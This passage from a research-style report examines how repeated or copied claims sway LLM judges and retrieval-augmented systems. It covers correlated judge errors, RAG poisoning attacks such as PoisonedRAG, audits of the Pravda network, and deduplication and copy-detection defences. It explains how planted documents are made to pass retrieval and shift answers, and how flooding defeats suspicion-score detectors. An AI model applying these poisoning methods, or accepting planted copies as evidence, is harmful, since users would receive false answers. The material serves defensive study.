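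*BAIT* (2026) applies the idea of illusory truth to repetition within a text. Its annotators marked news articles in which a claim appears at least twice without further support, and the benchmark tests whether models can find such passages. Finding them is a different ability from resisting them, as the CALM results for GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 show.

No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of repeating a claim within an answer. One could take an answer that mentions the lead in Eastmere's water once and make two longer versions, one that states the claim twice more and one that adds equally long sentences about something neutral, such as the town's location. Judges would rate both the truth of the claim and the quality of each answer, to distinguish higher truth ratings from a general preference for the text. The results would probably vary between models, as they did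 in Bouleimen and colleagues' simulated news feeds.

### Repeated samples from one judge

Developers often try to make a verdict more reliable by collecting several and choosing the most common one. They can put the same question several times to one model, whose output is partly random, or ask several different models. Both methods treat agreement as evidence, but Condorcet's theorem supports them only if errors in the verdicts are independent.

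Asking the same judge again can correct random mistakes, but not mistakes the judge makes nearly every time. Suppose a judge has a 98% chance of being right on three quarters of the questions and a 2% chance on the rest. A single verdict is right 74% of the time. The majority of nine verdicts is right 75% of the time, because the judge almost always repeats its mistake on the hard questions. Nine independent judges that were each right 74% of the time would have a correct majority 94% of the time.

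This imaginary judge would repeat 96% of its verdicts, close to the rate Lukassen and colleagues measured for real judges. On questions from real users, Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeated 96.4% of its verdicts when given the same prompt again, but agreed with the dataset's preferred answer only 80% of the time. Six of the eight typed decision models repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts. Nine identical verdicts from one of these judges are therefore little more reliable than one. Some of the preferred answers may not have been better, so the share of repeated mistakes is uncertain.

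### Why judges in a panel make the same mistakes

A panel of different models should make fewer identical mistakes than a single model that answers several times, but the benefit depends on how many mistakes the panel's members share. Suppose there are two panels, and every judge in both is right 80% of the time. In the first panel, the judges' errors are independent. In the second, every judge gets the same 10% of questions wrong and has an independent 8/9 chance of being right on each remaining question, which also gives 80% overall.

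| Number of judges | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, some shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% |
| 9 | 98% | 90% |

With shared errors, adding judges cannot raise the accuracy above 90%. These errors also can't be detected from disagreement within the panel, since every judge gives the same wrong answer. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a more gradual version of this idea. Each model has a hidden score for a question, which combines a part shared by all the models with a part of its own, and the model errs when the score crosses a threshold. A difficult question therefore makes every model more likely to err, but some may still answer correctly.

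In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how independent the judges on a real panel were. The nine judges came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the most common label.

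The following formula converts the correlation between errors into a number of independent votes:

Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges, and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. φ is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same items. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Five judges were equivalent to almost 2. At this correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to less than 2.6.

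The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%. In a simulation where judges had the same individual error rates but voted independently, the panel's predicted accuracy was about 94%. On two other sets of sentences and a test that compared answers, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, but a developer would need questions with known answers to identify that judge in advance. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Across the four tests, the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

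Unanimity was still informative, but much less so than it would be with independent votes. All nine judges agreed on 319 items in the main test, and they were wrong on 9.1% of these. With independent judges, the expected error rate would be about 0.02%. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was wrong on 37% of the items. A developer could reasonably use disagreement to decide which items a person should check, but not treat unanimity as proof.

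Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since the people who labelled the items often disagreed, but ambiguity does not explain most of the result. On items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes. In the answer-comparison test, where the correct choices were fixed in advance, the correlation was 0.44.

Judges from different developers were only slightly less correlated than judges from the same developer, with an average correlation of 0.39 compared with 0.44. The most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60. When Kohli asked the judges to reason step by step, the average correlation rose to 0.46 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

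### Shared errors on other tasks

Other studies, using different measures, also find that models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) counts how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On some tests, they did so 60% of the time, while two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would match a third of the time. Accurate models and models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often than others did. If that pattern continues, a panel of the strongest models may also be one of the least independent.

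*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement on wrong answers. When several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but counting votes could not identify which model to believe.

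The correlation was higher still in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. By the formula for effective votes, three such forecasters count as about 1.2 independent ones. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an unforeseeable event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction.

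None of these studies establishes why the models agree on wrong answers. Training on much the same text is a plausible cause, and a common misconception in that text could mislead all of them. A question may also contain a wrong answer that looks attractive to any reader. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know how often each wrong answer occurs in the training text.

Judges can also be misled by the same text even if they don't share a belief. Lukassen and colleagues checked whether the same altered prompts changed the verdicts of different judges. In a comparison of two language models from 2026, padding the clearer answer changed the second judge's verdict in 46% of the cases where it had changed the first judge's, and in 10% of the cases where it had not. For claimed majorities, the figures were 16% and 9%. A text that misleads one judge is therefore more likely than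 average to mislead another, but often does not.

A panel of judges offers little protection against false claims when every member reads the same copied reports. Suppose the four judges in Metales and colleagues' experiment formed a panel that accepted a claim if at least three of them did. If their verdicts were otherwise independent, the experiment's acceptance rates imply that the panel would accept about 16% of the false claims after one report and 89% after three copies. The extra votes would all come from one source, so the copies would have to be removed before the judges read them.

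## Flooding a retrieval system with copies

Unlike a language model's weights, which its developer controls, the documents that a RAG system searches are often not all under anyone's control. Anyone can publish a web page, and many employees can add files to a company's collection. Flooding means adding many documents with the same claim to a collection to change a system's answers. For example, a seller of bottled water might publish twenty pages saying that Eastmere's tap water contains too much lead. The extra pages could influence the retriever, the generator or both, but one page may be enough to change the answer.

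### Two conditions for success

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) described one of the first such attacks on RAG systems and set out two conditions that a planted document must meet. The document must rank in the top k results for the attacker's chosen question (the retrieval condition), and it must cause the generator to give the attacker's answer when included in the context (the generation condition).

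They tested the two conditions on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. They planted five texts for each question among 2.7 million genuine passages and gave the generator the top five results.

| What the planted texts did | Share of the top five places they took | Questions answered with the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the question but asserted no answer | 100% | 3% |
| Asserted the false answer only | 48% | 69% |
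| Did both | 96% | 97% |

When the attacker added five texts that met both conditions, the eight language models tested gave the attacker's answer to 88% to 99% of the questions across three collections. The attacker needed no access to the retriever or the language model. All eight models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now several generations old.

Copying a page doesn't raise any document's score, so it helps with retrieval only if the page already ranks near or above the cut-off. Copies can affect the generator only if at least two of them reach the prompt, where repetition may make it more likely to favour the claim, as in Schuster and colleagues' experiment.

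### Whether success needs a majority

Zou and colleagues also set how many of the five texts given to the generator were planted. The table shows the percentage of questions the generator answered with the false claim.

| Planted texts in the top five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54 | 44 |
| 2 | 76 | 64 | 65 |
| 3 | 84 | 78 | 84 |
| 4 | 90 | 88 | 93 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

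Success rose with each added text. Averaged over the three collections, the second text added 20 points, the third 14, and the fourth and fifth 8 or 9 each. The third text gives the planted texts a majority, but it produced no jump in success.

A generator that follows the majority could still produce these figures. The genuine passages were the ones the retriever ranked highest, and some may not have answered the question. If only one of the four did, one planted text would tie with it and two would outnumber it. The number of planted texts needed for a majority would then vary between questions, so average success would rise gradually. To test for a majority rule, an experimenter would have to count only the passages that give an answer.

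*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) gave two models three passages per question and varied how many were false. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The main analysis covers only the questions each model had answered correctly without any passages (74 for GPT-4o and just under 50 for Llama 3.1 8B).

| False passages out of three | GPT-4o, wrong answers | Llama 3.1 8B, wrong answers |
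|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

GPT-4o's errors increased most when no genuine passages remained, not when false passages became the majority. Llama's increased most when two of the three passages were false, which Yigit-Sert describes as a sharp break. But the second false passage led to only about five more wrong answers, compared with three for the first, so this is weak evidence of a threshold. Both models also got about four in ten questions wrong with no false passages. Yigit-Sert suggests that the automatically retrieved Wikipedia passages may have been noisy or incomplete.

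Zou and colleagues' figures for Natural Questions allow a rough estimate of how much copies add at each stage. If a planted text has a 50% chance of reaching the top five, and the attack never succeeds without one, a single text succeeds 24% of the time (a 50% chance of getting in × a 48% chance of success once there). If an attacker plants five texts that reach the top five independently, at least one gets in 97% of the time. This alone would raise success to about 47%. Because several texts usually get in, the total is 75%.

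The true gain is probably smaller. If the five texts were near-identical copies that were always retrieved together or not at all, they would succeed 50% of the time. Even then, the gain from having several texts in the prompt combines two effects, since each text repeats the claim and displaces a genuine passage.

### What a single document achieves

*Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) provides some evidence for separating these effects. It repeated the PoisonedRAG attack on newer models, using 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. With one planted passage, Llama 3 8B included the false claim in its answers to 60 HotpotQA questions and 64 from Natural Questions. With five, those numbers rose to 96 and 92. A model with 70 billion parameters was nearly as vulnerable on HotpotQA, including the false claim in 57 answers with one passage and 95 with five.

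They then took the successful attacks and generated each answer again, keeping only one planted passage and not replacing the others. When they had planted five passages, at least one was enough by itself for the attack to succeed in all 96 HotpotQA cases and in 91 of the 92 from Natural Questions. The five planted passages would usually have filled the top five results, so the one that remained had little or no competition. This suggests that the other four had helped mainly by keeping genuine passages out. Repetition may still have an effect when a genuine passage is present, and the test was easy to pass because a case counted if any one of the five passages was enough.

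The success rates for a single passage are also too high, because they include answers that mentioned the false claim only to question or reject it. When GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer endorsed the claim, the number of successes for Llama 3 8B fell from 60 to 35 on HotpotQA and from 64 to 42 on Natural Questions. GPT-4o-mini gave no clear verdict on another 9 of the HotpotQA answers.

Other attacks use very few documents. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) and *ToxicRAG* (2026) both limit the attacker to one document per question, and the first reports better results than earlier attacks. *InceptionRAG* (2026) uses documents in pairs. One pair succeeded more than 91% of the time on Natural Questions and more than 92% on HotpotQA, so additional pairs could add little, but additional documents helped considerably on MS MARCO, where retrieval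 was harder.

Frequency cannot explain these successes when the claim appears in only one document. The generator accepts a relevant but false document, just as it would probably accept a true one.

### The Pravda network and the first audit

The best-known suspected case of flooding outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* describes how these seemingly independent sites republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and government agencies. Most of their output is therefore copied. According to a NewsGuard report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the network targets 49 countries and published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned in early 2025 that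 the network seemed aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, then tested ten chatbots on false claims that the network had spread. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. According to Gizmodo, they debunked the claim 48% of the time and gave no response 18% of the time. Ridl, a site that publishes analysis of Russian affairs, reports that 56 of 450 answers, or 12%, included links to Pravda sites.

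Sadeghi and Blachez attribute these results to the network's huge output. But a chatbot could repeat a claim because it found a single Pravda page, or because the claim also circulated elsewhere. To show that volume mattered, NewsGuard would have needed to compare claims that appeared on many Pravda pages with claims that appeared on few.

### Data voids

A data void is a query for which few or no reliable documents exist, so whoever publishes on it supplies the results. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argue that data voids explain most chatbot references to the Pravda network better than deliberate manipulation does. They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, relying on obscure questions, and not separating answers that repeated a claim from those that flagged it as disinformation.

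In April 2025, researchers gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They used four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 |
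| Very specific claims found on Pravda sites | 5 | 160 | 20 |
| Broad claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |

Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Copilot gave nearly all the answers with Pravda links, while Gemini gave about two-thirds of the answers that supported false claims. Most answers that supported false claims therefore did not come from a cited Pravda page, although a chatbot may use a page without citing it.

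Flooding should work best where there are few genuine documents to displace. This weakens Alyukov and colleagues' argument that successful manipulation would have produced Pravda links for all types of prompt. Lawfare argues that manipulation and data voids can work together, since repeating a story across fringe websites can fill a void. Alyukov and colleagues also acknowledge that some voids may be artificial. A better test would compare claims that equally lack reliable coverage but appear on different numbers of Pravda pages. None of the published audits seems to include such a comparison.

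The network's size could also help it even if the retrieval system doesn't give repetition too much weight. A network that republishes millions of articles will have a page on many obscure subjects that no reliable outlet covers. One page may be enough for each such subject, so the range of subjects could matter more than the number of copies of any one claim.

Data voids can close when reliable sources respond. In November 2025, a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) tried two of NewsGuard's prompts, including one about the claim that Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social. ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false and linked to fact-checkers. The test was informal, and the chatbots had probably also changed since NewsGuard's audit.

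### Why the 2026 audits disagree

The largest audit so far found low rates of agreement with Kremlin narratives. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), Greene and Shapiro report putting 6,000 questions to five leading models and collecting nearly 90,000 answers. An automated system, described in their *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), generated the questions from both documented propaganda and ordinary news. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions were about those narratives, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites but cited reliable news sources far more often.

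An audit restricted to data voids gave a very different result. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), commissioned by the Global Disinformation Index, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims with little or no mainstream coverage. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims, and both repeated the claim in about 70% of them, though many of these answers named the source or added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all 128), and Mistral did so in 48% (about 34% of all 128).

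In a third audit, the British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models for their handling of claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian propaganda organization founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study, about one in six answers supported or amplified the organization's claims, 31% used them without naming the source, and 52% rebutted them.

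| Audit | Questions | Models | Answers | Supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | False claims spread by the Pravda network | 10 | 450 | 33% ("repeated") |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13 prompts, mostly on obscure claims | 4 | 416 | 5% |
| Demos, 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned organization | 5 | 3,000 | About 17% |
| GDI, 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 2 | 256 | 20% and 34% ("presented as true") |
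| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | Propaganda narratives and ordinary news | 5 | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% |

The choice of questions and the definition of support probably explain more of the difference between the audits than sample size does. GDI deliberately chose subjects without reliable coverage, while most people probably ask about subjects that major outlets cover. The audits also tested different models at different times. Greene and Shapiro say earlier work overstated the problem mainly because it lacked scale, but a small sample can make the rate too low as easily as too high, and the small audit by Alyukov and colleagues also found a low rate.

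The type of product matters too. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, describes a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard that used false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

### What individual cases rested on

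One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral's eight answers ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence and added that it had found only Russian state media reports citing the ministry, with no independent confirmation. Several outlets had therefore repeated one source, as in the Eastmere case. But the main difficulty was the lack of competing pages, since even a single report of the ministry's statement would have been the only direct answer available.

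Another test by GDI suggests that removing known propaganda sites does not solve this problem. When GDI blocked 191 of these sites from Claude's searches, the number of answers with the sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim did not clearly change, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The claims may have reached Claude through other websites, or the wording of the questions may have suggested them.

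The Demos audit describes a case where Mistral confirmed a false story about senior Ukrainian officials mining cryptocurrency at state power stations. InternetUA names only one source for the answer, an article from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. This suggests that the answer came from a relevant page with no competing pages, not from many copies of the story. Demos also warns about people placing false material on websites that look trustworthy. This would exploit a model's tendency to favor credible sources and would not require many copies.

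Chatbots also cite sanctioned outlets directly, as Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported in July. In September, Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) described similar findings by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF). One reason may be that these outlets are easier for chatbots to access. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a report by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, notes that state media from Russia, China and other countries are free to access, while leading newspapers usually charge readers or block AI crawlers. A subject can therefore be a data void for a chatbot even when it has plenty of good coverage.

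Volume could matter more in training, where a model may process many copies of the same text. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use as training data. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. This is still a tiny share of an archive that adds roughly two billion pages a month, and developers filter it before use.

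The lab also tested whether a large Llama model from 2024 could complete older propaganda articles from their opening sentences. The model reproduced almost word for word an article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model did not reproduce articles from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from that operation's site. Repeated copies of one text may have been easier to memorize than many different pages, but Meta may also have filtered out the other operation's site. The test did not measure whether the model would rate the articles' claims as true.

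### When overweighting repetition changes the answer

Even a generator that gave copies the right weight would be vulnerable to many of these attacks. The reader in the earlier example starts with a belief of 0.5 and treats every source as right 70% of the time. If five copies assert a false claim and nothing contradicts them, the reader leans towards the claim whether the copies count as one source (0.70) or as five (0.99). If an independent document denies the claim, the reader stays undecided when the copies count as one source but accepts the claim when they count as five. Overweighting therefore changes the answer only when a competing document or the model's parametric knowledge would otherwise have kept the model from accepting the claim.

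On Natural Questions, Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded 48% of the time when one of the top five texts was planted and every time when all five were. Repetition in the prompt can therefore explain at most about 52 percentage points of the attack's success. Dahal and Xiong's tests suggest that much of this difference came from displacing genuine passages.

The share is harder to estimate for real chatbots because the audits do not report how many retrieved documents were copies of each other. It is probably close to zero in a data void, where one page can supply the answer, and should be largest on disputed subjects where reliable pages reach the prompt but copies outnumber them.

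## Defences that count sources instead of copies

Copies can help a false claim by filling the top k results and by making the claim seem better supported to a model that overweights repetition. Telling a model that several reports share a source is an unreliable defence, as the tests on judges showed. Most defences instead remove copies before a model reads them, or change how the system combines evidence from different documents. Another option is to train the model to respond less to repetition.

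### Finding near-identical text

Deduplication software usually breaks each document into shingles, which are short overlapping runs of words. With five-word shingles, the first covers words 1 to 5, the second words 2 to 6, and so on. The software then compares two documents by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles in the two combined.

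Calculating this ratio for every pair of documents in a large collection would take too long. MinHash, which Andrei Broder introduced in 1997, estimates it from a short summary of each document. A hash function turns each shingle into a number that looks random, and the software keeps only the smallest number for each document. The smallest number across two documents is equally likely to come from any of their shingles, and the documents match only if it comes from a shared one. The probability of a match therefore equals their Jaccard similarity. The software repeats this with many hash functions and uses the fraction that match as its estimate.

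Metales and colleagues measured copying in news with software that linked articles using 64 hash functions, five-word shingles and a threshold of 0.6, then joined the linked articles into groups of copies. They tested it on two kinds of copy, using 200 articles. The first was an edited reprint without the dateline, agency credit, first line or last 30% of the text. The software linked 92% of these to their originals. The second was a rewrite by phi4, which they had told to keep every fact, name and number. The software linked none of the 200 phi4 rewrites, and none of those by Llama 3.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

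Comparing shingles misses rewrites because changing one word changes every shingle that contains it. A 100-word text has 96 five-word shingles. Replacing one word in the middle changes five of them and lowers the similarity to 91/101, or 0.90. Replacing five widely spaced words lowers it to 71/121, or 0.59, which is below the threshold. The typical phi4 rewrite had a similarity of only 0.04, so an operator would have to lower the threshold almost to zero to catch it.

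### Diversity reranking

Diversity reranking leaves copies in the collection but makes the system less likely to choose several of them. The standard method, maximal marginal relevance, dates from 1998. It builds the list of results one document at a time, choosing the document with the highest value of:

λ × Sim(document, query) − (1 − λ) × highest Sim(document, any document already chosen)

Sim is a similarity score, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator sets. At λ = 1, the method ranks documents by relevance alone. Lower values penalize documents that resemble those already on the list.

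In the Eastmere example, six reprints each had a relevance score of 0.82 and the laboratory's report had 0.80. Suppose the three background documents have relevance scores of 0.75, 0.72 and 0.70, and λ is 0.7. Suppose also that similarity is 0.95 between any two reprints, 0.75 between the laboratory's report and each reprint, and 0.5 between every other pair. The method selects a reprint first. A second reprint then scores 0.7 × 0.82 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.289, while the laboratory's report scores 0.335 and the background documents score 0.340 to 0.375. The final top five contains one reprint, the three background documents and the laboratory's report.

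These are the same five documents that the system would return if the operator had deleted the extra reprints, but the laboratory's report now comes last instead of second. The method penalizes the report too, because a denial resembles the story it denies. One more background document with a score of 0.70 would push the report out of the top five. The method would also penalize similar reports from five laboratories that had each tested the water.

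Metales and colleagues' tests of embedding models show that this problem is hard to avoid by measuring meaning. The models gave independent reports of the same event a typical similarity to the original article of 0.84 to 0.94, and gave rewrites 0.89 to 0.98. With the threshold set to flag 5% of a comparison set of other articles, the models caught 46% to 75% of the rewrites.

### Entity novelty

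A rewrite usually keeps the names and numbers of the original, while a reporter who covers the event separately tends to find another witness or figure. Metales and colleagues based a test on this difference. Their software extracts the names, dates, amounts and quotations from each report, then calculates:

Novelty = |E(r) \ E(o)| / |E(r)|

E(o) is the set of items in the earlier report, and E(r) is the set in the later one. The numerator counts the items in the later report that are missing from the earlier one. The software flags the later report as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4. If a rewritten story about Eastmere contains ten items and eight are in the agency's story, its novelty is 0.2. If the laboratory's report also contains ten items but shares only three with the agency's story, its novelty is 0.7.

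| Later report | Number tested | Flagged as a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite by phi4 | 200 | 91% |
| Rewrite by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 | 90% |
| Rewrite by Llama 3.2 | 200 | 81% |
| Rewrite by phi4 with invented details | 200 | 74% |
| Ordinary news article from the same source | 63 | 17% |
| Independent report of the same event | 100 | 1% |

The test caught most machine rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of the 100 independent reports. But it missed most of the ordinary articles that shared a source, because journalists who rework a press release or agency story usually add names and figures of their own. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would catch 30% of these articles, but would also flag 5% of the independent reports.

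The test compares items, not statements, so two articles can have low novelty and still contradict each other. If the laboratory published a short denial that mentioned only the town, the agency and the agency's figures, the software would treat it as a copy of the story. An operator who kept only the earliest report in each group would delete the denial. None of the 100 independent reports tested this case specifically.

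Simpler methods may work nearly as well. Comparing names and numbers but not quotations detected ordinary rewrites just as well. It did better when the rewriter had invented details, because a method that includes quotations counts an invented one as new. A standard measure of word overlap that gives more weight to rare words also separated rewrites from the 100 independent reports about equally well.

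### Showing a judge one report from each group

Metales and colleagues tested whether removing copies keeps a small language model from learning false claims. They added a judge to their simulated stream of true and false reports to decide which claims the model should learn. As before, each copied false claim had ten copies, while half of the true claims had only one independent source, 30% had two and 20% had three. The researchers simulated the copy detector rather than running it on these short reports. They set it to miss each copy with a probability of 8%, the rate they had measured for edited reprints.

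The judge received every report in one condition and only the earliest report from each detected group in the other. The table gives the percentage of claims each judge accepted.

| Judge | True claims, all reports | True claims, one per group | Copied false claims, all reports | Copied false claims, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 28 | 24 | 56 | 35 |
| phi4 | 51 | 50 | 57 | 33 |
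| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 | 84 | 75 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 67 | 63 | 47 |

Removing copies lowered the acceptance rate for false claims by 10 to 24 percentage points and for true claims by at most about 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited least because it already accepted most claims after a single report.

In this simulation, copies did most of their harm by leading the judge to accept false claims, not by repeating those claims in training. A model that learned from every report gave 86% of the false answers about invented people, and one that learned each claim only once gave 83%.

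### Why counting groups fails

An operator might try to do without a judge and accept any claim that appears in at least two groups of copies. In the simulation, this rule accepted 57% of the copied false claims, even though the detector recognized 92% of copies. Every copy that the detector misses looks like a second source, so the rule fails if it misses even one of the ten. The probability of at least one miss is:

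1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 0.57

An attacker can raise this probability by adding copies. It is 81% with 20 copies and 92% with 30. To keep it at 5% with ten copies, the detector could miss only about one copy in 200.

Requiring three groups would lower the figure for ten copies to 19%, because the detector would have to miss at least two of them. But the stricter rule would also reject most true claims, since 80% of them had fewer than three independent sources in this simulation. The two-group rule already accepted only half of the true claims.

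The formula assumes that the detector's misses are independent, which may be too pessimistic. Metales and colleagues had phi4 write ten rewrites of each of 20 articles and ran the entity-novelty test on them. The test missed at least one rewrite in 15% of the sets, whereas the same overall number of misses would have affected 46% of the sets if they had been independent. Detection seemed to depend more on the original article than on chance differences between rewrites. When the rewrites included invented details, the test missed at least one in half of the sets.

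### The test on real articles

Metales and colleagues then ran both detectors on 15,084 real news articles into which they had inserted the claims. Copied false claims appeared in real groups of reprints, and reworded false claims appeared in the sets of ten rewrites. True claims with two sources appeared in pairs of articles that the researchers had labelled as independent reports of the same event. The table shows the percentage of claims that two judges accepted.

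| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 51 | 49 | 34 | 24 |
| False, copied | 57 | 9 | 56 | 7 |
| False, rewritten | 67 | 14 | 62 | 9 |
| False, rewritten with invented details | 67 | 34 | 62 | 25 |
| False, from two coordinated sources | 62 | 61 | 30 | 30 |

The defence worked better here than in the simulation, partly because the software could link a report to any copy already in a group. A rewrite that differed too much from the original could therefore still match another rewrite, which raised the linking rate for plain rewrites to 99%. The entity-novelty test was essential, because text similarity alone linked none of the rewrites.

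The result for copied claims is too favourable because the researchers found those groups of reprints with the same text detector they were testing. The results for rewrites do not have this problem. In both cases, the judges read only the outlet's name and the sentence containing the claim, so a judge or generator that reads whole articles may respond differently.

The loss of true claims also depended on the judge. Removing copies lowered the share of true claims that phi4 accepted by about 2 percentage points, but it lowered Llama 3.2's share by 10 points, nearly a third of the true claims it would otherwise have accepted. Llama 3.2 relied heavily on the number of reports, so copies had also led it to accept true claims.

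### Suspicious patterns in the retrieved documents

Some defences look for signs of an attack in the documents retrieved for a single question. *GuardRAG* (2026) retrieves more documents than it needs, removes duplicates, groups the rest by meaning and discards groups that look coordinated. This reduced the success of several attacks on six language models without extra model calls. But signs of coordination can be too weak to detect when the system has retrieved only a few planted documents. The method may also discard honest documents that agree closely, because they can look coordinated too.

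A single well-placed document could get past *GuardRAG*, while planting many passages could help an attacker get past other detectors. Dahal and Xiong tested defences that calculate a suspicion score for the retrieved passages and decline to answer if it is too high. These became much less effective as the number of planted passages rose, probably because planted passages no longer stand out once they make up most of the context.

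### Truth discovery

Research on combining databases offers another way to detect copying. Truth discovery estimates which of several conflicting values is correct and how accurate each source is. *Integrating conflicting data* (Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava, 2009) added copy detection to these estimates. The main idea is that shared errors are much stronger evidence of copying than shared correct values, because independent sources rarely make the same mistake (*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, 2009).

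Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers. The table compares independent sources with a pair in which one copies the other completely.

| What the sources share | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| The same wrong answer | 0.004 | 0.20 | 50 |

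Three shared errors multiply the odds of copying by 125,000, while ten shared correct answers multiply them by only about 9. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so each shared error multiplies the odds by 5 instead of 50.

This method requires knowing which answers are wrong, but working that out requires knowing which sources copy. The algorithms therefore start by estimating the true values and use them to estimate each source's accuracy and the copying between sources. They then estimate the true values again, giving copied values less weight, and repeat the process. *Data Fusion* (2015) reports a case study in which accounting for accuracy and copying significantly improved the results.

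Truth discovery does not tolerate a fixed number of planted documents. It needs sources that have answered many of the same questions, so it would work better on a network of websites with thousands of articles than on five new pages about Eastmere. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that it also fails when websites copy a good source, because they then share few errors. A network could exploit this by reprinting accurate news for months before publishing a false story. The survey adds that copying is harder to trace when it is indirect, as when several sources copy one original or copy each other in a chain.

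### Answering from each document separately

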